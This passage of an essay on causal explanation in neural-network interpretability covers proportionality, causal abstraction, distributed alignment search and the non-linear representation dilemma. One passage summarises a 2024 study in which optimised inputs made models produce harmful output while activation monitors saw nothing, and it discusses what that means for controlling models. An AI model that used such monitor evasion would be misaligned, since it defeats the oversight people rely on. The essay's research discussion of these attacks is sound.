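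The paper connects this with ambiguous manipulations. Painting a target red is ambiguous, since the painter could use scarlet or crimson, but the effect on Sophie is determinate because she pecks at both. Causal feature learning, a machine learning method, uses the same idea to construct variables, grouping low-level states together if and only if setting them has the same effect. For Sophie, it would put all the red hues in one group and all the others in a second. The proportional cause is then the coarsest variable whose values all have determinate effects. It is also the most informative, because "red makes her peck" implies that she pecks at crimson as well as scarlet, which we can't infer from "scarlet makes her peck".

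Every layer of a network has a perfectly proportional cause of the answer. To construct it, we group together the activations after that layer, at all positions, from which the later layers compute the same logit difference. Each group then has a determinate effect, and merging any two would make the effect indeterminate. In the third network of the table, this cause is the readout 2h1 − h2. In a real network, the groups may have no simple description, and listing them would only restate what the later layers do. Proportionality can therefore show that f is the wrong variable for explaining an output, but a variable can be proportional without being a useful explanation.

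List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, build proportionality into causation itself. On their account, a property makes a difference to an effect if, in all relevantly similar situations, the effect occurs when the property is present and doesn't occur when it is absent. Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more and does nothing at lower doses, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. The property "at least 150 mg" meets both conditions. "More than 50 mg" fails the first, because 100 mg would not have worked, and "exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because 200 mg would also have worked.

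This can reverse Kim's exclusion argument. List and Menzies discuss an experiment by Richard Andersen's group, which used the average firing rates of neurons to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average. If the monkey would have reached for the same target with a different sequence realising the same intention, then the particular sequence was sufficient for the movement but did not make the difference to it. In that case, the intention made the difference, and it excludes the sequence as a cause. List and Menzies say that this happens when a causal relation is realisation-insensitive, meaning that the effect does not depend on how the cause is realised. Experiments are needed to establish whether a given causal relation is like this.

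### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, counts both red and scarlet as causes, because some intervention on either would change whether Sophie pecks, so he does not think the higher-level cause excludes the lower. He treats proportionality as a virtue that explanations have in degrees. The scarlet explanation is worse because it leaves out the other shades that would also have made her peck. He also considers a stricter test, which requires every intervention that makes a given change to the cause to produce the same change in the effect. On that test, f is a cause of the output only in the first of the three networks. Woodward finds neither test more correct, though he notes that the strict one is very demanding.

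In his view, a higher-level explanation is good enough to use alone if the low-level details are conditionally irrelevant to the effect. This means that changing them can change the effect, but makes no further difference once we fix the higher-level variables. For example, the target's shade makes no further difference to Sophie once we fix that it is red, and if f is 6, it makes no further difference to the first network whether the activation is (5, 1) or (3, 3).

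Conditional irrelevance is much stronger than multiple realisation, which requires only that different low-level states can realise the same higher-level state. A medium cholesterol level meets only the weaker condition, because it has two realisers with opposite effects. Conditional irrelevance also suggests a reply to Kim. A state with many realisers can make a uniform difference to an effect if the effect doesn't depend on which realiser is present.

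Woodward admits that complete conditional irrelevance may be uncommon. Even for a gas, temperature, pressure and volume make the arrangement of the molecules irrelevant to its large-scale behaviour in almost every case, but not all. He accepts weaker versions in which the exceptions are rare or lie outside the range of states likely to occur. He also expects some psychological explanations to fall short, because facts about neurons plausibly affect behaviour even when the psychological facts stay the same. In those cases, an explanation that mixes the two levels is better than a purely psychological one.

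Rellihan argues in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation* that states defined by their causal role fail the test, although redness and temperature pass. This would be a problem for features that researchers identify by role across several models. For example, a repeated-name feature might also make a comma more likely in one model but not in another. The feature's effect would then be determinate for the name but ambiguous for the comma.

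### The choice of variables

All these criteria compare a cause with its alternatives, so somebody has to choose the alternatives. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, uses this to criticise an earlier definition of Woodward's, which required each value of the cause to go with a different value of the effect. A variable with just two values, scarlet and cyan, meets this requirement as well as one with the values red and not-red, because Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. Anyone can construct such a variable by pairing the exact state that occurred with one exact state that would have led to a different result.

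Activation patching with a single pair of prompts uses a variable of this kind. It compares one activation with one replacement. If f is 4 in the first and 6 in the second, a change in output could equally have been caused by the change in f or by some other difference between the two activations.

Franklin-Hall argues that the obvious repair, requiring the variable to cover every possibility, makes the cause too broad. Suppose Sophie also pecks when someone feeds her, tickles her chin or stimulates her cerebellum. The most complete cause of her pecking is then "a red target or food or tickling or stimulation", which hardly explains why she pecked this time. Grouping together all the activations that lead to the same answer likewise does little to explain why a model gave that answer in a particular case.

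Woodward concedes that his earlier definition failed. Under his new one, we should prefer, among true causal claims, those that more fully represent what the effect depends on. A variable limited to scarlet and cyan leaves out most colours. A complete list of shades, with a rule for which ones Sophie pecks at, leaves out nothing and is as good as red, so the definition allows the coarser variable but doesn't require it. The definition also doesn't favour combining colour and tickling into one variable, because a single variable cannot represent that an experimenter can vary the two separately, or that a blindfold would block the effect of colour but not of tickling.

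Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, gives another reason to stop at red. Changing the target to cyan is one way of making it not red, so the red explanation contains everything in the scarlet-or-cyan one. Unlike the red explanation, the lumped one omits the fact that changing the colour alone would have stopped Sophie pecking.

McDonald argues in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* that which variables are suitable depends on the situation. A variable must have a value for every relevant possibility, and no two of its values may hold at once. A variable with only the values scarlet and cyan is therefore suitable near a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips, but not where a chip could be any colour.

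These replies work better for pigeons than for networks. We already know that colour and tickling are separate variables, but interpretability researchers are still trying to find out which directions in an activation to treat as separate. McDonald's reply does apply to networks, but it makes the range of possible activations part of the causal claim. A feature could have a uniform effect across the activations that ordinary text produces, but not across all those a researcher could write into the network.

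Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, doubt that proportionality bears on the autonomy of higher-level causes at all. They measure it, along with the related notion of specificity, in bits of information:

proportionality = information shared by cause and effect ÷ information in the two together

specificity = information shared by cause and effect ÷ information in the effect

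Suppose Sophie sees four colours equally often, two of them shades of red. The exact colour carries 2 bits and her response carries 1 bit, all of it shared with the colour. The exact colour therefore scores 1/2 for proportionality, while whether the colour is red scores 1. Both score 1 for specificity, because either one determines her response. Gebharter and Eronen conclude that specificity is the more informative measure for questions about autonomy.

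Specificity can also measure how much a feature leaves out. A readout cannot share more information with the output than the whole activation does, and it shares as much only if the rest of the activation is conditionally irrelevant over the inputs considered. Suppose h1 and h2 are each 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability. The output 2h1 − h2 then has four equally likely values, so it has 2 bits of information. The activation contains both bits, but f contains only 1.5 of them, so its specificity is 0.75. The missing half bit is which entry is on when f is 1, the case that corresponds to a medium cholesterol level.

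### Setting the same value in several ways

Conditional irrelevance can be turned into an experiment:

1. Choose a value for the feature and collect several activations that have it. One can come from moving the original activation along the feature's direction, others from different inputs or from adding changes at right angles to that direction.
2. Insert each activation into the same run and record the output.
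3. Do the same for a second value of the feature.
4. Compare how much the outputs vary at one value with how much they differ between values.

In the second network of the table, the outputs at f = 6 span 0.4, while raising f has an effect of about 2. In the third, they span 6, while the average effect is only 1. The separate outputs are important because the average can hide the ambiguity. In the third network, (5, 1) and (3, 3) give 9 and 3, which average to 6, the same as the output for (4, 2).

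A wide spread does not prove that the feature is spurious. Two different activations with the same f must differ in some other readout, here h1 − h2, and that readout may itself be a feature. In the indirect object task, the repeated name can first occur at the same position in two sentences that contain different names, so their outputs should differ. A fair test therefore keeps the other features known to matter at their original values and varies whatever remains, which means it tests the whole list of features together.

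Wang and colleagues' patching of the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small comes close to this design. For given values of the two signals these heads carry, the names' absolute positions barely affected the output, but neither signal determined the output by itself. Such experiments and causal scrubbing usually report averages, which could hide effects that cancel out.

Emneby and colleagues found a related failure with birth years in Llama-2-7B. Swapping the year worked along some of the directions that decoded it but not along another. "Changing the birth year in the activation" was therefore an ambiguous manipulation, because its effect depended on which direction was taken to represent the year.

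There is more dramatic evidence that the same *behaviour* can occur with different activations. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues attacked monitors that read a model's activations for signs of harmful output, including probes, sparse autoencoders and detectors of unusual activations. They optimised added text, or changes to the model's input representations, to make the model produce harmful output while its activations looked harmless. The monitors caught almost none of these cases, and the attacks still succeeded over 90% of the time. When the researchers retrained the monitor on all previous attacks before each new one, the attacker still found new activations that evaded it more than 70 times.

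Some AI safety researchers argue from this result and from self-repair that neural computations are multiply realisable. They conclude that explaining a model by its internal causes may be of limited use for predicting or controlling what it does.

The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. A test of conditional irrelevance keeps the readout fixed and checks whether the behaviour changes, whereas the attacks changed the monitors' readouts and kept the behaviour. The attacks show that harmful output can occur without the readouts, so the readouts fail List and Menzies's second condition. This is a serious defect in a monitor, but a cause can fail that condition because the effect has several causes, as food and tickling also cause Sophie's pecking. The readout may still have a uniform effect when it is present. The attacks also do not rule out some other feature that all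 the harmful runs share. Activations at every layer can always be grouped by their effects, but the grouping may be too complicated for a monitor to learn from examples.

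## When a network realises an algorithm: causal abstraction

Explanations of a network usually involve several variables. On the standard account of GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, for example, the model detects the repeated name, passes on which name it was and where it first occurred, then copies the other name. A network could give the same answers as this algorithm without following it. Causal abstraction is the field's main formal account of what it means for a network to follow an algorithm. It treats both as causal models and requires matching interventions on them to have matching effects.

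### Two models of one system

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values and a mechanism. The mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. A neural network fits this definition, with activations as the variables and mechanisms fixed by the weights. So does a simple algorithm. Their example takes four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1, and compares two pairs:

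B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0

B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B1 = B2, otherwise 0

C is therefore 1 if both pairs match or neither does. Psychologists use tasks like this to test whether infants and animals can recognise a relation between relations.

Setting B2 to 1 replaces its mechanism with a constant, so A3 and A4 no longer affect the answer.

To compare a network L with an algorithm H, we need two translations. One, τ, turns states of the network into states of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

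τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the algorithm. If the only interventions are choices of input, meeting this condition means that the algorithm correctly describes ordinary runs. Interventions on intermediate variables are a stronger test, because two algorithms that give the same outputs for the same inputs can respond to them differently.

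### Constructive abstraction

Constructive abstraction is stricter than exact transformation, which can mix the network's variables in complicated ways. It assigns each variable of the algorithm a set of network variables and a function that computes the algorithm variable's value from the values in that set. The sets don't overlap, and some network variables may belong to none of them.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that any such alignment consists of three steps: drop the variables that belong to no set, merge each set into one variable, and group the values of each new variable. They compare the last step to describing the pigeon Sophie's target as red instead of crimson.

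Merging values is safe only if the merged values have the same effect on everything else in the algorithm. Constructive abstraction therefore requires a form of conditional irrelevance. Total cholesterol could not be the only variable between diet and heart disease, because the two ways of having a medium total have different effects.

It is easy to overlook this requirement. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate the three steps with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

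larger number = ½(y1 + y2 + x1 + x2)

Here y1 is x1 − x2 and y2 is x2 − x1, with negative values replaced by zero. The resulting algorithm records only which number is larger, then outputs that number. This describes every ordinary run correctly. But suppose the inputs are 2 and 5, and we patch in y1 and y2 from a run on 4 and 1, where they were 3 and 0. The algorithm then records that the first number is larger and outputs 2, while the network outputs ½(3 + 0 + 2 + 5) = 5. The network uses the size of the difference, which the merged variable leaves out, so the last step fails the paper's own definition.

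Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, point out that values can be grouped by what produces them instead of by what they do. Suppose that whenever a diet leads to medium total cholesterol, half the people have high LDL and half have high HDL. Their average risk of heart disease is 45%, whichever diet they followed. Total cholesterol summarises the effect of diets, even though setting it to medium in some other way could lead to a risk of 10% or 80%. Constructive abstraction rules out this grouping because it must also correctly predict the effects of such interventions.

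### The matching-pairs network

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network that realises the pair-matching algorithm. Write ReLU for the function that turns negative numbers into zero. The first layer computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)  h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)  h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

The second layer computes

k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)  k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)

k3 = h1 + h2  k4 = h3 + h4

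and the output is

y = k1 + k2 − 0.99 k3 − 0.99 k4

The network's answer is "same relation" if y is 0 or less, and "different relation" otherwise. When each input is 0 or 1, k3 is 1 if the first pair differs, k4 is 1 if the second pair differs, and k1 + k2 is 1 if exactly one pair differs.

| Pairs | k1 + k2 | k3 + k4 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 0 | 0 | 0 | same relation |
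| One differs | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | different relation |
| Both differ | 0 | 2 | −1.98 | same relation |

(A final ReLU, which their version includes, turns −1.98 into 0 and leaves the answer unchanged.)

The alignment assigns h1 and h2 to B1, h3 and h4 to B2, and y to C. B1 is 1 if h1 = h2, and B2 is 1 if h3 = h4. The second layer belongs to no variable of the algorithm. The state B1 = 0, meaning that the first pair differs, has two realisers, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

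### One interchange intervention

In work on causal abstraction, activation patching is called interchange intervention. The source is the input that supplies the values, and the base is the input whose run receives them. Let the base be (1, 1, 0, 1), where only the second pair has unequal entries, and the source (1, 0, 0, 0), where only the first pair does. We copy h1 and h2 from the source run to the base run in the network, and B1 in the algorithm.

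| Run | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | y | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base with the source's first pair | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network and the algorithm agree on all three runs. Both original runs give "different relation", yet the patched run gives "same relation", so the patch can't have worked by copying the source's answer.

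The remaining interchange interventions are easy to check. On any input, the pair (h1, h2) is (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the pair (h3, h4) has the same three possible values. Patching can therefore produce only nine combinations. The output depends only on whether each pair is (0, 0), which is also what B1 and B2 record, so all nine agree with the algorithm.

An alignment of the same network that assigns only h1 to B1 fails. When the first pair is (0, 1), the pair differs, so B1 is 0, but h1 is also 0, as it would be for a matching pair. Copying h1 from such an input into the base above therefore leaves y at 0.01, while changing B1 to 0 in the algorithm changes C to 1.

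Even the correct alignment holds only for values that the inputs can produce. If we set h1 to 300 while h4 is 1, y is 299 − 297.99 = 1.01, and the network outputs "different relation" although both pairs of activations indicate a difference.

### Why trained networks need new coordinates

Nobody should expect a trained network to keep its variables in separate neurons like this. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network that computes "p and q", where each input is 1 for true and 0 for false:

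h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

The answer is "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. The network is always right, but each neuron mixes both inputs.

Suppose p is false and q is true, so the activation is (−0.34, 0.94). We want to make the network behave as if p were true, using a source input in which both are true and the activation is (0.60, 1.28). Copying only h1 gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the answer is still "false". If h1 represented p, the answer would have changed to "true".

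The inputs are still there, in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees:

p = 0.94h1 + 0.34h2

q = −0.34h1 + 0.94h2

Copying the source's value of the first coordinate and then rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28). These add up to 1.88 before rounding, and the answer becomes "true". In the terms used earlier for features, p is the readout along the direction (0.94, 0.34), and setting it with the usual recipe produces the same activation.

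A change of coordinates like this, which loses no information, is called a translation. A network that has no constructive abstraction in terms of its neurons may have one after translation.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for the right coordinates automatically. It requires a trained network, a proposed algorithm, a place in the network to search and the number of coordinates to use for each variable. For a single variable, it works as follows.

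1. Start with a rotation R, which converts an activation h into new coordinates Rh.
2. Run the network on a base and a source. Replace the first k coordinates of the base's activation with the source's, rotate back and finish the run.
3. Make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and record its answer.
4. Use gradient descent to adjust R so that the network gives that answer a higher probability. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is large when the probability is low.
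5. Repeat with other bases and sources.

Training changes only R, and the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. DAS optimises R so that swapping the variable has the predicted effect, whereas a probe is trained to predict the variable.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps after which network and algorithm agree ÷ all swaps

If the base and source are always the same input, this is ordinary task accuracy. A score of 100% over all possible swaps means that the algorithm correctly predicts the network's answer after each one. Lower scores measure how closely the algorithm approximates the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that any such measure depends on how one compares the two results, how often one tests each intervention and how one combines the scores. The average could be 99% even if the algorithm is always wrong on a rare type of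 input, but a worst-case score would show this failure.

### Equality and entailment

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained small networks on the matching task with random vectors in place of 0s and 1s. The networks were perfectly accurate on vectors they hadn't seen in training. The researchers then tested three algorithms that all solve the task but compute different intermediate variables. The table gives the range of interchange intervention accuracies over six combinations of layer width and number of swapped coordinates.

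| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.67 | 0.49–0.53 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.85–0.99 | 0.54–0.65 | 0.50 |
| Which item comes first | 0.49–0.52 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.50–0.52 |

For the first algorithm, a search through groups of whole neurons in layer 1 reached only 0.60, and the whole-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73, so the rotation was essential. The scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three attempts and come from the data used to fit the rotation.

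A layer might get a high score for "the first pair matches" by storing both items and leaving the comparison for later. To test this, the researchers looked for a second rotation that would separate the first item's identity from the rest of the learned subspace. Accuracy was only 0.50 to 0.51, so the network seems to have already replaced the two items with their relation.

The same test had a different result in a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and about half contained a negation, which reverses the answer. An algorithm with one variable for negation and another for whether the first word entails the second scored 1.00 in layer 9. However, the subspace for entailment could be split into parts for the two words, with accuracies of 0.97 to 0.98. At that layer, BERT was storing the words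 themselves, not only whether one entails the other. A perfect score therefore does not establish that the network has already computed the variable.

DAS can also find something to manipulate in a network that has learned nothing. In small networks with random weights, DAS's accuracy stayed at chance, but it rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. Geiger, Wu and colleagues take the small-network result as reassurance that DAS cannot create behaviour from random structure. The large-network result is less reassuring because real language models are also large.

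### Checking prices in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues were the first to apply the method to a large language model, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. Alpaca was prompted to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and it was right 85% of the time. The researchers compared four algorithms using their version of the method, Boundless DAS, which also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

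| Intermediate variable | Best accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits together | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two algorithms are compatible, because the first only omits one of the second's variables. Both did far better than a random rotation, while the other algorithms did only slightly better. The first algorithm's score exceeds Alpaca's own accuracy because a swap sometimes puts the model into a state in which it answers more reliably.

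Wu and colleagues searched only from the first digit of the price onwards, but the two limits come earlier in the prompt. Alpaca may well represent the limits at those earlier positions. Their low score suggests only that Alpaca does not carry them forward as a single variable that can be swapped.

The learned coordinates also worked in new settings. A rotation fitted on prompts with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 had an accuracy of 0.94 on those limits and 0.95 on limits of $2.51 and $5.51. The two-limit algorithm scored 0.83 when irrelevant text was added before the instruction, and also when the prompt asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, it still scored 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer.

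These transfer tests are the strongest evidence in the study. In a version of the model with random weights, Boundless DAS reached up to 69% accuracy, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%). It could also find coordinates that shifted the output to the tokens "dog" and "give". But the accuracy of the alignment found in this random model fell to zero on every transfer test and on another random model.

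Where the search succeeded, each variable took up 5 to 10% of the representation, or roughly 200 to 400 of Alpaca's 4,096 dimensions. Researchers usually equate a feature with a single direction, which is much smaller.

Later studies look for linearly encoded variables in many other tasks. Geiger, Harding and Icard list work from 2025 on arithmetic, on how models track which property belongs to which entity, and on sentences with displaced words, such as "What did she buy?". They also describe a 2025 study in which Huang and colleagues used variables located in a model to predict its behaviour on new versions of a task, such as the price task with amounts in Turkish lira instead of dollars. Roughly, the models gave correct answers when they processed the new input with an algorithm they already used.

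Rotations can't find every kind of variable. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols with an activation's direction encoding the symbol and its size encoding the position. But Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no example of a variable realised non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. Even so, a failed search is weak evidence that an algorithm is absent, because the researchers may have looked in the wrong place or used the wrong kind of translation.

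### Ablation and mediation as special cases

Ablation compares a network with a very simple algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give this algorithm three variables: the input X, a switch Z and the output Y. When Z is 0, Y is the network's normal output. When Z is 1, Y is the output the researcher predicts for the network without the ablated part. Ablating that part in the network corresponds to setting Z to 1. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if the prediction is right for every input.

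This algorithm has a variable for whether the part is missing, but none for what the part represents. Ablation can therefore show that a network uses a feature without showing how. Testing a circuit by disabling everything outside it has the same form, except that Z stands for whether the rest of the network is disabled.

For mediation, the algorithm is a chain from the input X through a mediator Z to the output Y. The mediator carries the whole effect if, for every change of input,

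indirect effect through Z = total effect

In that case the algorithm needs no separate arrow from X to Y. The earlier network with y = a + b + ab fails this test. The indirect effect through B was 2 and the total effect was 5, so the algorithm also needs an arrow from A to y. The residual stream after any layer, taken over all positions, passes automatically because everything later is computed from it. Complete mediation is therefore weak evidence of what the mediator represents.

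Causal scrubbing uses only replacement inputs that agree with the original on the variable being tested, so it never requires the algorithm to predict a changed answer. An interchange intervention can also use a source input that disagrees on that variable, and the algorithm must then predict how the answer changes. To pass this test, the overly inclusive accounts that always pass causal scrubbing would also need to predict the output for each new combination of values.

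### What counts as implementing an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard turn this into a general definition, under which a system implements an algorithm if some permitted translation of the system has the algorithm as a constructive abstraction. They are responding to an old problem in philosophy. Under early accounts, a system implemented a computation if its states could be mapped to the computation's states in the right order, but critics showed that such mappings are far too easy to find. David Chalmers therefore required the system's parts to have the same causal relations as the computation's parts, a requirement that causal abstraction makes precise.

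The definition still depends on which translations are allowed. If any translation is allowed, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task, under mild conditions.

One of their examples shows that even a tiny circuit can give odd results. Suppose D1 records whether the first pair matches, D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D2. D1 has no effect on the answer. But B2 is 1 exactly when D1 = D2, so the circuit's states translate one-to-one into those of the pair-matching algorithm. Setting B1 to 0 in the algorithm corresponds to setting D1 to 0 in the circuit and replacing the mechanism for D2 so that D2 is 1 exactly when A3 and A4 differ.

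Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that many people would deny this circuit implements the algorithm. They are inclined to say that it does, because the translation lets someone control the circuit through the algorithm's variables. In their view, the intuition against it is really about what makes a good explanation. An implementation explains more if it helps predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further training, and this is more likely if the variables are native to the way the system works.

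This separates two useful ideas, but it weakens the meaning of "implements". The circuit never combines D1 with D2, so only the experimenter's translation recovers B2. A rotation can also combine activations in ways the network does not, which is a reason to test it on new inputs, as Wu and colleagues did.

### When a state represents something

Calling B2 a representation that the second pair matches adds a claim about meaning. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three criteria from Harding's earlier work. For a state R to represent a property P in a task:

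- Information: R carries information about P.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: R can represent P wrongly.

Probes test the first criterion and interventions test the second. In the matching-pairs network, h3 and h4 together meet both, because they are equal exactly when the second pair matches, and changing whether they are equal changes the answer. This assumes the inputs and outputs already have meanings, such as two facial expressions and a judgement about them. The causal role of h3 and h4 can then determine what they stand for, but it can't supply the meanings of the inputs and outputs.

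The third criterion seems easy to meet when we intervene, because setting B2 to 0 when the second pair matches produces a wrong answer. It is harder to apply to mistakes the network makes without intervention. Suppose a network almost implements the pair-matching algorithm, but one unequal pair puts it into the state that normally indicates a match, and it then answers wrongly. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents that pair as equal.

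But a second algorithm, identical except that it treats this one pair as a match, fits the network perfectly. Under that algorithm, the state means "the pair matches or is this particular pair", so the state is correct. We can call the state a misrepresentation only if we prefer the algorithm that fits the network less well.

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest several reasons for such a preference. The first algorithm is simpler, and simpler algorithms may predict more about new cases. A larger system might also treat the wrong answer as an error and correct it, which would move the network towards the first algorithm over time. Swapping activations in the network as it stands can't establish either reason, because the algorithm with the exception scores higher on those tests.

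## Whether intervention results single out one explanation

Several algorithms often fit a network equally well, so their scores give no reason to prefer one over another. Philosophers encountered an extreme version of this problem decades ago.

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that ordinary physical objects implement every computation of a simple kind, and in 1992 John Searle argued similarly that a wall could be running a word processor. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock is never exactly the same from moment to moment, so over four seconds it passes through four different physical states. If we count the first and third as A and the second and fourth as B, the rock goes through the program's states in order. We could do the same for any other program with four steps.

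David Chalmers replied that such a mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. A program also determines what would have happened from a different state, and nothing about the rock corresponds to that. He further required that the system's parts have the same causal relations as the computation's parts, a requirement that causal abstraction makes precise. But Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that a 2025 theorem revives the argument about the rock in a stronger form, which applies even to mappings that correctly predict the effects of interventions.

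### Any algorithm for the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider what happens if the translation of a network's activations into new coordinates can be any reversible function, not just a rotation. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one. This is true of all finite strings of text.
2. Every layer keeps different inputs apart, so no information about the input is lost.
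3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would make the rest of the network give it.
4. The algorithm fits into the network. Each of its variables can have a neuron to itself, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

They prove that any algorithm for the task is then an abstraction of the network, in the sense that it correctly predicts the result of every interchange intervention. The theorem covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network, so it doesn't imply that multiplication is an abstraction of a network that adds. But causal abstraction then can't distinguish between different ways of reaching the same answers, which it was supposed to do.

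The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second, if we ignore rounding. They acknowledge that the third can fail, because the final weights of some language models may prevent certain tokens from ever ranking first.

The proof builds the translation one layer at a time. Under the second assumption, each activation identifies the input it came from, so it determines the value of every variable in the algorithm. The translation puts the current variable in one coordinate and the remaining information in the others. An interchange intervention then combines the variable from one run with the remaining information from another. Many of these combinations never occur in ordinary runs, so the translation can map each of them to an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The third assumption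 guarantees that such an activation exists, and the first leaves enough room to keep the translation reversible.

Suppose, for example, that a network computes "p and q". Its hidden activation is (p, q), and it answers yes if the two entries add up to more than 1.5. A rival algorithm checks whether p and q are equal, records the result as E, and answers yes if E and p are both 1. This algorithm always gives the same answer as the network, but the network never compares p with q.

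Our translation has one coordinate for E and another for a label saying which input this was. Ordinary runs produce four combinations of the two. Swapping E between runs produces four more, and we can choose their activations freely:

| E after the swap | Input label (p, q) | Algorithm's answer | Activation we choose | Sum of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | yes | (7, −2) | 5 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | no | (−1, 2) | 1 |
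| 0 | (0, 0) | no | (−4, 3) | −1 |
| 0 | (1, 1) | no | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.6 |

The network now gives the predicted answer after every swap. The comparison of p with q happens in our translation, not in the network.

### Untrained networks with perfect scores

The theorem only proves that a suitable translation exists, and it might be impossible to find in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network in place of the rotation.

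The first experiments used small networks trained on the matching-pairs task. With rotations, the variables for whether each pair matches were again much harder to manipulate in the third layer than in the first. With the more flexible translation, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers. The conclusion that the network stores these variables in early layers and not in late ones therefore depends on allowing only rotations. In a network with random weights, the most flexible translation reached over 80% accuracy in the first layer, where guessing gives about 50%.

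Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, a task that only the two largest learn. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Yet the flexible translation reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models of every size. An untrained model can't identify indirect objects, so the ability must have come from the translation, which was trained on the right answers.

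Even with the flexible translation, accuracy stayed at about 50% for one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first item in the matching-pairs task. Geiger, Harding and Icard take the difficulty of learning such translations as a sign of how contrived the translations are. Sutter and colleagues instead attribute it to the limited capacity of the translation they used, since further experiments suggested that the information was present. In any case, the difficulty clearly did not extend to the other variables.

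### Restricting the translation

The obvious response is to go back to rotations, which the theorem doesn't cover and which gave much more sensible results in the Pythia experiments. For the 410-million-parameter model, accuracy with a linear translation rose roughly as the model learned the task, while accuracy with the most flexible translation was nearly 100% throughout training. There is also a reason to expect linear variables, since later parts of a network can easily read information available as a weighted sum.

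But a successful search then depends on an assumption about how networks store information, so it can't be used to establish that assumption. Some networks store information in other ways. A linear search may miss variables that the network uses, while an unrestricted search will find variables that it doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They are inclined to read the Pythia results as support for linear representation, but admit that they can't justify this formally. Even the linear translation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned some of the task too.

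*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) goes further and describes a method that learns no translation. The method keeps some of the network's activations, replaces the mechanisms of others, and uses the retained activations as the simpler model's variables. This rules out tricks like the one in the table, but a variable spread across many neurons no longer appears as a single variable.

Another response is to require that the translation work on new inputs. The perfect scores on Pythia came from new sentences that used names seen in training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy was low. This is a good test, and the alignment that Wu and colleagues found in a random version of Alpaca failed a similar one. But it isn't decisive, because a sufficiently large translation trained on enough names could presumably learn the general rule, and would then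 pass the test on an untrained model too.

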